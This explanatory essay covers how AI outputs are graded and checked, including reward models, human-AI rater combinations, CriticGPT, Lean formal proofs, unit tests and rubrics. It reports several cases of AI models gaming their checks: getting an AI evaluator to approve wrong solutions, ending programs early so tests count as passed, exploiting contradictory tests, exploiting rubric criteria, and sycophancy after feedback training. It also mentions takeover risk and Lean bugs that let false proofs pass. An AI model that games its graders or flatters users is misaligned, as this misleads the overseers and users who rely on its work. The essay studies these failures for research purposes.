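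Even with a strong grader, training made the model's answers worse in some respects. When the panel judged by the grading criteria, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts. When it judged overall quality without the criteria, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points and lowered factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded answers for including something, and much less penalised false or irrelevant statements. Even a physician who applied these criteria perfectly would give the same scores. The emphasis on inclusion is a plausible explanation for the decline, but Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setting and haven't shown that it was the cause.

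An evaluator's weaknesses may show up only after long training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve reasoning problems, basing its reward on an AI evaluator's answers to questions about the model's work. The model improved at first, but much later its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising, because it had found ways to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Including prompts with known answers prevented the collapse, even when they made up only 1% of the total.

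Good scores on a test of reward models don't rule this out. *R-Align* (2026) found that reward models that explain their choices often pick the right answer for unsound reasons. On one benchmark, an AI judge found this at a rate of 59% for one model and 40% for another. A reward model that relies on a superficial cue can pass such a test and then fail in training, when the model being trained learns to produce the cue without the quality that used to come with it.

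### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The clearest public case in a deployed model came from training on user feedback. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment isolating the effect of the button-based reward.

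Automated evaluations of the update were generally positive, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company promised to add one and to give testers' judgments more weight.

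This confirms that training on approval can make a commercial model worse in ways that approval doesn't reveal. It provides little evidence about expert labels, because the experts were the ones who noticed something wrong, and the fault was excessive agreement, which is easier to recognise than a false claim buried in a technical report.

### Feedback from users and labels from paid raters

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has made deployed models misleading, but doubt that the original experiment shows much about training on paid raters' labels. They rely on the differences between users and raters. A user who presses thumbs-up has usually written the prompt and may want a particular answer to be true, while a paid rater normally judges someone else's question, follows instructions and can lose work for careless labels.

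Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward model learns more sycophancy when the people who wrote the prompts also rate the responses than when independent raters do, because people may favour answers that match their own beliefs. They have not tested this. If they are right, it complicates the practice of having experts evaluate reports on their own questions, since they may not notice a mistaken assumption in what they asked.

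The paid crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' data also tended to favour answers that matched the user's views. But none of these experiments trained a model on labels from specialists in their own field and then measured whether its wrong answers became harder for such specialists to catch. Companies that buy expert labels could run that test, but they would need reliable reference answers for the same questions.

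Some researchers expect the problem to become much more serious. Paul Christiano, who pioneered RLHF and recently joined OpenAI's board, warned in Toronto in November 2026 of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He is partly concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expected better graders to help only for the next few generations of models. His forecast also depends on how fast models improve and what goals they come to pursue, which experiments on raters can't determine.

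## Combining human and AI raters

An AI rater may be able to check what an expert has no time to check, and the expert may notice the AI's mistakes. Human-AI complementarity means that people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. Some experiments have achieved it, but on average, people working with AI do better than people alone and worse than whichever is better alone, the people or the AI.

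### When a combination can beat both raters

Suppose people and an AI judge the same items. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of items where only the people are right the opportunity, $\Omega$, because using their answer there would correct an AI error. The share where only the AI is right is the risk, $R$, because using the people's answer there would replace a correct one. Someone who always picked the right answer when either side had it would beat the more accurate side by

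$$\min(\Omega, R)$$

The more accurate side's score already includes the larger share, the items that only it gets right, so choosing perfectly between the two sides' answers adds only the smaller share, the items that only the other side gets right. If people are right only on items that the AI also gets right, $\Omega$ is zero and they add nothing, even if they are right 80% of the time.

Shi and colleagues measured both shares on 3,957 items, which included factual questions, unsafe plans by AI agents and conversations in which an AI might be lying. Groups of three people recruited online voted on each item, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet judged the same items.

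| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The AI alone was right on 65.3% of items and the people on 62.5%. Choosing perfectly between their answers would give 78.0%, while choosing at random would give 63.9%, slightly worse than using the AI for everything. To match the AI, someone would have to choose correctly in 55% of the cases where exactly one side was right. As in the DeepFact audits, combining raters who make different mistakes improves accuracy only if something, such as the AI's confidence or the person's, predicts who is right.

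Shi and colleagues chose tasks that both people and AI often get wrong, so the potential gain from combining the two is probably smaller in ordinary rating work. Their results also give a reason to pay for human ratings instead of adding another AI, because the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini were more correlated with each other (0.60) than a model's errors were with people's (0.41).

### What happens on average

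Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis.

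| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Many studies report only the comparison in the first row, which makes AI assistance look like a success. In the 2026 analysis, only 171 of the 1,955 results also included the AI's performance alone.

In the 2024 analysis, the combination of people and AI outperformed both when people were better than the AI at the task (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI was 73% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. At identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI was 73% accurate, and the two together were 90% accurate.

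People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a specialist should gain most from AI help in areas where she is still more accurate than the AI. Where the AI is more accurate, letting her make the final decision will often make the labels worse.

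Both analyses offer weak evidence that dividing the work between people and AI is better than having both make the same decision. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, which is too few to settle the question. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that some division of labour was associated with better results, but the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents also searched for papers and extracted the data for that analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

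### Sending uncertain items to people

The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues used deferral by confidence. The AI rater's ratings were final for sentences where its confidence was high, and people rated the rest.

The AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations and reasoned to a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded the runs with formatting errors, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of runs that produced it became the AI's confidence. For example, if 30 of 33 runs produced the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 0.91.

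This number measures how consistently the AI reaches a verdict. It helps predict errors only if the AI is less consistent on the sentences it gets wrong, as it was here. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was 87.7% accurate, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for their majority votes. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority votes.) But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower.

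| AI confidence | Sentences | AI correct | People correct | Correct after deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 1,513 (92%) | not used | about 1,513 |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | about 169 (60.5%) | about 200 (71.3%) | about 200 |
| All | 1,918 | about 1,682 (87.7%) | | about 1,712 (89.3%) |

The improvement comes to about 30 more correct labels. People spent roughly 61 hours rating the 280 sentences, or about two hours for each extra correct label, assuming the experiment's average pace and number of ratings per sentence. Having people rate everything would have taken nearly seven times as long and produced worse labels than the AI alone.

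The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and more than half of those errors (about 125) never reached a person because the AI's confidence was above 0.62. Even if specialists had judged all 280 deferred sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues picked 0.62 because it was among the thresholds that worked best on these same sentences, so the measured gain is probably a little too large. Deferral also beat the AI at a range of other thresholds below 0.74, which suggests that the gain isn't just a result of choosing 0.62.

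The people in this experiment were not specialists. For the reference labels, three raters with training in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the truth. They reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate. But trained raters are most likely to be wrong on the hardest sentences, and a few dozen wrong labels among the 280 could change a result that depends on 30 sentences.

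### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people judge the deferred sentences, even though it was worse at judging them than people were. They compared ten groups of raters, each in a different condition. One group worked without help, one saw only the AI's search results, and one saw those results with selected quotations. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and one saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts.

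Only the search results with quotations clearly raised overall accuracy.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Sentences the AI got right | Sentences the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in the bottom row. Every sentence counted as either accurate or inaccurate, so people who saw a wrong verdict with its reasoning did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. This is over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI advice so often that people are less accurate than they would be alone.

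Raters who see only quotations have to decide what they prove, whereas they could simply adopt a verdict that came with a plausible explanation. The quotations may also be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. This fits the DeepFact audits, where better evidence also seemed to matter more than a better auditor.

The best display depends on which items people receive. The AI was wrong on about 40% of the deferred sentences, so the harm from showing its verdicts nearly cancelled the benefit. It was wrong on 12% of the full set. If each display had the same effects there, people would be about 81% accurate with verdicts and 77% with quotations alone. A developer who tested the displays on a typical mix of sentences might choose verdicts, then send people the uncertain sentences on which verdicts do the most harm.

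Warnings that the AI could be wrong, which all the groups with AI help had read, did not prevent over-reliance. In a separate test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus made people without AI help more accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong. But raters who were offered the bonus and saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than people working alone.

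### What changed when the raters had practised

To get enough votes per sentence, Jain and colleagues repeated the quotation display with more people. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences. Combined with the AI's ratings of the other 1,638 sentences, overall accuracy was 91.3%, the highest in the study's main comparison.

Practice could account for some of the improvement, because the run was open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first round. A later round with practised raters makes this look likely. Their majority votes brought the combined accuracy to 90.3% without any AI help and 90.5% with the quotations, a difference of about four sentences.

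Practice improved raters' accuracy about as much as the AI's evidence had. On the deferred sentences, the accuracy of unaided individuals rose from 67.3% in the earlier comparison to 74.1%. This was slightly higher than the 73.3% that less practised raters had reached with quotations. When practised raters saw everything the AI produced, including its confidence, their accuracy fell to 70.0%.

Specialists may be more like the practised raters, who already knew how to find and weigh evidence. But when checking a long technical answer, a cardiologist may know which trial would settle a question and still benefit from an AI that can find the relevant paragraph much faster. None of these experiments tested that.

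### Harder and more varied tasks

Rishub Jain has since led two larger collaborations to test whether the result holds on other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people recruited online with GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, long documents, graduate-level science and deceptive behaviour. The AI was right on 68.9% of the test items, and the majority vote of the human raters was right on 49.9%. Deferral raised accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 952, which could easily be chance.

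People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and confidence did little to identify those items. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at predicting whether it was right. The best methods kept the AI's answer for 93% to 99% of items, so people rarely changed the final answer.

Xu and colleagues also had the AI break questions into smaller parts and give people the parts where its confidence was low. This helped with some factual and reading questions but failed on deception, because the AI often broke down the wrong problem. For a conversation about gardening, the AI might give people the gardening advice to check when the question was whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Similarly, an expert who checks only the parts of a literature review that an AI selects could find every claim sound and miss that the conclusion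 is wrong.

Shi and colleagues found much more room for people to help, since people were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7% of items. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human ratings, with several rules for choosing between the human and AI answers. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test items, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better of people alone and AI alone.

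AI assistance made this worse by removing many of the useful disagreements. Without help, people were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. When they saw Sonnet's three most likely answers with reasons, they were right on only 20.6%. Their accuracy across all items barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because they did better on the items Sonnet got right.

A method that split tasks into parts raised people's overall accuracy to 64.5%, but it cut their accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items its AI model got wrong. The overall score alone would not have shown that people had become less useful as a check on the AI.

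The comparison probably exaggerates the harm because the AI assistants couldn't search the web, while the AI raters could on two factual datasets. People were therefore sometimes working with worse information than the AI they were supposed to correct. On one of those datasets, the list of three answers cut people's accuracy by 26.3 points.

Neither project used specialists. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts could change the results considerably, especially on graduate-level questions where knowledge of the field is essential. Such experts would be right more often where the AI is wrong, but finding those cases might remain just as hard.

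### AI critics

A rater can combine her own judgment with an AI critic's by using its list of possible errors to decide what to check. For example, confirming that a program fails when given empty input takes much less time than searching the whole program for faults.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of stories and articles. For one test, people wrote summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw and recorded what it was. Other people then listed as many flaws as they could find. They found the deliberate one 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with eight AI critiques to choose from.

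Raters found more real flaws with AI help, and the proportion of false ones hardly rose. To check that raters weren't just accepting everything the critic suggested, the people who wrote the summaries judged whether each listed flaw was real. The writers accepted 71% of the flaws listed with AI help and 73% of those listed without it.

A critic may still fail to mention an error it could have detected. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could detect flawed answers and how well they could explain the flaws. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities closed as models grew. So a rater can't assume that an answer is correct when a critic reports no errors.

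### CriticGPT

OpenAI developed this idea into CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* with contractors from the group that produced ratings for ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used in the test, and spent a median of about 50 minutes reviewing each answer. They were much closer to expert raters than the people in the deferral experiments.

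To train CriticGPT, OpenAI had contractors add subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors had access to an AI critic and were asked to make sure it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then compared several critiques of the code, and could easily tell whether a critique had found the bug because they had planted it themselves. OpenAI trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

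CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, even though the contractors had fifty minutes and relevant experience. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors missed bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. The contractors also sometimes didn't know a particular software library, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

The planted bugs gave CriticGPT an advantage because it had trained mostly on such bugs. The researchers therefore also used errors that ChatGPT had made on its own and a human rater had already caught, which tend to be easier for people to find. On this second set, contractors working with CriticGPT wrote much more complete reviews than contractors alone. These teams were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer problems that didn't exist.

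| Reviewer | Serious problems covered | False or trivial problems reported |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most |
| Contractors with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT | Between the two |

Contractors contributed mainly by deleting bad comments from CriticGPT's reviews. Each contractor started with a review already filled in and could edit it. They often kept comments unchanged or removed them, but less often added their own. The contractors and CriticGPT complemented each other, because at the same rate of false alarms, they covered more problems together than CriticGPT could alone. But this depended on the contractors being able to tell which criticisms were wrong.

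People's preferences between reviews are harder to interpret, since longer reviews can seem better. The two sources also describe the 63% preference figure differently. The paper's abstract gives it as the rate at which AI critiques were preferred over human ones on ChatGPT's naturally occurring errors, while OpenAI's announcement gives it as the rate at which CriticGPT's critiques were preferred over ChatGPT's. Planted bugs provide a more reliable test because a review either mentions the bug or doesn't.

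### Errors caught and errors invented

A critic that lists more problems will usually catch more real ones, and it will also invent more. To adjust this balance, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT produce 28 candidate reviews for each answer and selected the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for the review, $n$ is the number of passages it criticises, and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each passage. Suppose one review scores 2.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 1.4 and criticises five. A bonus of 0.1 puts the first review ahead, 2.2 to 1.9, but a bonus of 0.3 puts the second ahead, 2.9 to 2.6.

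McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between missed and invented bugs would produce the best training labels. A rater may approve a bad answer because the critic missed a bug, or reject a good one because the critic invented one. Invented bugs also take time to check. If the rater runs out of time before checking the criticism, her label may reflect how convincing the critic was instead of how convincing the answer was.

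CriticGPT also found problems outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When it flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the criticism in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who judged "flawless" answers without CriticGPT gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

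That difference exaggerates how much the criticism itself helped people. The 24% covers only answers where the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. Much of the difference may come from the critic picking out suspicious answers, and some reviewers may have accepted a convincing but mistaken criticism. Even so, using the critic is an inexpensive way to decide which labels to check again.

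The experiment used fairly short pieces of code, and the bugs were often in one place. It also didn't compare a model trained on labels made with a critic to one trained on labels made without a critic, so it doesn't show that better reviews lead to a better model.

### From critics to routine AI review

OpenAI has since used automated review for its own software. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI systems now write code faster than people can check it thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, reported that the automated reviewer checks every code change proposed at OpenAI and gets positive reactions 80% of the time.

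Those reactions show that programmers find the reviews useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the system misses, because a programmer can't react to a warning that never appeared. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to game its checks.

For preference data, developers can use people to find a model's weak points and leave most of the labelling to AI. In each of eight rounds, Liu and colleagues, whose reward models were described earlier, tested the current reward model on pairs that people had labelled, then collected similar unlabelled pairs for language models to label. They collected up to eight for each pair the reward model got wrong. For pairs it got right, they collected fewer the higher the probability it gave the correct answer, with up to four at a probability of 0.6 and only one at 0.9.

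Unlike deferral by confidence, this method can find errors that the reward model makes with high confidence, as long as people have labelled a similar pair correctly. The second stage lacks this protection because Liu and colleagues kept existing labels without further review if the reward model strongly agreed with them. The resulting models beat other open reward models on seven benchmarks.

### The human share as AI raters improve

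The gain from deferral is

$$s(h - a)$$

where $s$ is the share of items that go to people, $h$ is people's accuracy on those items and $a$ is the AI's. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, people received 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 percentage points more accurate on them, which gives a gain of 1.6 points. A better AI rater will tend to leave fewer uncertain items and do better on them. If it had reached 71.3% on the 280 deferred sentences, people would have added nothing.

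On some tasks, AI is already so accurate that people can add little. Xu and colleagues dropped one set of short factual questions from their deferral experiments because GPT-5-mini had answered 98.3% of them correctly, compared with 81.7% for majority votes among people. Even perfect human corrections could have added only 1.7 percentage points.

AI raters have done less well in specialist fields, although the evidence comes from older models that are much weaker than current ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on labelling tasks in finance, law and biomedicine, where experts had agreed on the answers. Four models averaged between 64% and 69%. The best scored 86.5% on a task about contracts but only 47% on another legal task. The test had no score for an expert working alone, so it doesn't show whether replacing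 the models with a specialist would have improved the labels.

Specialists could remain useful for longer than general raters because they are more accurate on hard questions. But they cost more, and each correction becomes more expensive as the AI makes fewer mistakes. Deferring to specialists only when the AI is unsure gives them no chance to correct errors it makes consistently. To find those errors, a developer also has to pay specialists to check some of the confident verdicts, and they will spend most of that time confirming correct labels.

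Jain and colleagues expect people to stay involved partly because AI systems can't fully predict what people will want in new situations. That is a good reason to ask people about their preferences, but it doesn't help a specialist decide whether two drugs interact.

Measuring what people contribute will also become harder, because the reference labels usually come from people. A human rater who makes the same mistake as the people who wrote the labels will get credit for correcting an AI that was right.

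## Checks that do not depend on the rater being convinced

Evaluators can avoid relying on a rater's impression by defining success before anyone sees the answer. A proof checker or a set of software tests then determines whether the answer passes, and good writing does not help a wrong answer pass. But if the definition has a gap, training will tend to produce wrong answers that pass because of it.

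### What a proof checker verifies

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the program mathematicians use most often for this. Its kernel, a small trusted component, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, earlier theorems or a short list of axioms. It therefore rejects a proof with a gap that a tired referee might overlook.

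Formalising a proof used to take too long for everyday use. People spent about 20 work-years formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In 2026, Anthropic's AI models wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. If the kernel accepts the proof's 13 million lines, somebody still has to read the statement they prove, but not the lines themselves.

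Kevin Buzzard, who has led a separate effort to formalise Fermat's theorem, shows why in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. A careless version in Lean might read

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \rightarrow a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Someone would soon notice this mistake, because a false statement has no valid proof. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

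### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, found by an internal Claude model. The problem concerns operators, which are linear rules for moving the points of a space. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that every complex operator in finite dimensions has an invariant line. In a Hilbert space, lengths and angles work much as in ordinary geometry. For decades, nobody knew whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space had a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed a bounded operator that has no such subspace.

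Small changes to the statement produce very different claims:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Some operator on a Hilbert space has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace | Proved in December 2026 |
| Some operator on a Banach space (a broader class) has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace | Known since the 1980s |
| Some operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has no nontrivial invariant subspace, closed or not | False |

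A closed subspace contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. If the subspace doesn't have to be closed, an invariant one is easy to find. For an operator $T$ and any nonzero point $x$, the finite linear combinations of $x, Tx, T^2x, \ldots$ form a subspace that $T$ maps into itself. This subspace can't be the whole space, because the finite linear combinations of countably many vectors never fill an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space.

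*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), an independent check, traced the definitions in the formal statement and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces and closed subspaces. The proof passed three separate checkers. When the auditor removed the condition that the subspace be closed, the proof failed, as it should. An error that replaced "Hilbert" with "Banach" would have been easier to miss, because the result would still have been true, though already known for about forty years.

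Two preprints from 2023 had argued that every such operator has a closed invariant subspace. One was by Per Enflo, who had constructed one of the Banach-space counterexamples. A mathematician comparing prose arguments would have had to find the mistake in one of them. The formal proof shows that both preprints are wrong without anyone having to find their mistakes.

### When the formal statement is too weak or too long to read

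The invariant subspace statement is fairly short because Lean's standard library, Mathlib, already defines the terms it needs. For Fermat's theorem, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a program matched the statement to Mathlib's version. Other theorems need many more new definitions. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, and Buzzard writes on Xena that he has met nobody who claims to have checked those carefully. He says the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it. The proof makes it unlikely that the statement is accidentally false, but the statement could still be too weak, for example if a faulty definition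 lets extra groups onto the list.

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported a few days later that 42% came with complete Lean certificates, but that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard puts the number of theorems with Lean code at 290. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't said it did. One paper concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

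OpenAI withdrew three of the papers for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, which is consistent with formal checking catching mistakes, but three papers with a sign error are weak evidence.

Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's formal proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. Lean can establish that a formal theorem is true, but a rater must still judge whether it matches the printed theorem. According to Anthropic's paper, AI models compared its formal proof with the printed one.

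People can also deliberately mislead readers about what a formal proof shows. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven small Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the seven use misleading definitions or types and pass every automatic check, so only someone who reads the definitions will notice. Two others use an extra axiom or a placeholder for a missing proof, which appears in Lean's list of the axioms used.

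Bugs in Lean are another risk. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text function whose logical definition gave an empty result where the compiled version gave the whole text. That contradiction made it possible to "prove" anything, including Fermat's theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms showed that the proof had relied on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

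Using several independently written checkers reduces the danger, since they are unlikely to share a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner, who works on Lean, hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless asked to.

### What two specialists added to a correct proof

In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) helped with an AI proof in a different way. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of $n$ numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to $n^2$, and much of the theory of algorithms assumed that no method could lower this exponent. An internal Claude model found a faster method while working on a question about cryptography. The new method takes time proportional to about $n^{1.9992}$, and the same idea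 speeds up finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network.

Anthropic shared the algorithm before publication with the two specialists, who replaced one part of the argument with known results, extended the method to a version where the questions arrive one at a time, and worked out which other hypotheses it refuted. They had tried a similar approach with different algebraic identities and failed, so they were well placed to explain why this one worked.

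This paper also has a formal proof, because Claude certified the main results in Lean after the specialists had finished writing. The formal proof establishes the running times. The specialists explain that the method builds on an algorithm from 1982 and that a closely related problem is no easier than before. A reader of the invariant subspace audit can trust the theorem without following its proof, but researchers need to understand a proof to build on its ideas.

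### Software tests and measured outcomes

A formal proof can cover every possible input to a program, while unit tests cover only the inputs somebody chose. Wen and colleagues trained a model on easy tests, and it learned to pass them without getting better at writing correct programs.

A model can also interfere with the test itself. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) report that a model OpenAI was training on coding tasks learned to end the program before all the tests had run. The grading software counted this as success.

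*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models exploit tests, using tests that contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions must fail these tests, so any program that passes has exploited them. On tasks drawn from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed more than half the time. A developer who trained a model on such tests would reward it for ignoring the instructions.

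Outcomes in the world can play the same role as tests. Suppose a model has to state the probability $p$ that a patient will bleed again within 90 days, and the true probability is $q$. A standard penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and what happens, counted as 1 for a bleed and 0 otherwise. On average, the penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

The expected Brier score, which penalizes a forecast by its squared error, is smallest when the stated probability $q$ equals the true probability $p$. If the true probability is 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.21, while a forecast of 0.95 receives about 0.27. Overconfidence therefore worsens the expected score, even though raters may reward assertiveness.

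The developer has to wait 90 days for each result, though, and a quicker measurement may be misleading. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, first reported in 1989, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that reduced irregular heartbeats. These patients died at a higher rate than those given a placebo. A model rewarded for improving heart rhythm would have learned to recommend the drugs.

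### Criteria written before the answer

Experts can also write down what a good answer should contain before they see one, as the physicians behind HealthBench did. Each criterion $i$ carries points $w_i$, which are negative if it describes a fault. A grader, usually an AI model, records $m_i = 1$ if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A common way to combine them is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

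Suppose a question about chest pain has three criteria. An answer earns 7 points for telling the patient to seek emergency care and 3 for asking about current medication, and it loses 5 for recommending a particular unsafe drug. An answer that does all three scores (7 + 3 − 5)/10, or 0.5. If it instead recommends a different unsafe drug that the experts didn't think of, it scores 1.

Writing the grading criteria before reading an answer prevents a persuasive answer from changing the expert's mind about what matters. It also divides a broad judgment into narrower ones, which are usually easier to make consistently. But an answer may still persuade the grader that it has met a criterion. The experts also have to anticipate the model's mistakes, which is hardest when the model knows more about part of the subject than they do.

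A model can also exploit criteria that reward correct content without penalizing errors. If an answer earns 6 points for naming the correct diagnosis and loses nothing for naming wrong ones, a model can list ten diagnoses and earn the 6 points whenever the correct one is among them. The decline in factual correctness that Mahmoud and colleagues found fits this pattern.

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) describes early training runs in which a model learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers responded by adding criteria to penalise the tricks they had seen. This can work for known tricks, but somebody has to notice each new one, and it won't be visible in the score.

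### Training answers to be easier to check

Another approach leaves the judgment with a person but trains the model to write answers that a person can check. More accurate models don't necessarily write answers that are easier to check. Petrov and colleagues compared correct solutions to competition problems and found that most of their measures of solution quality were only weakly related to accuracy. Solutions by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be.

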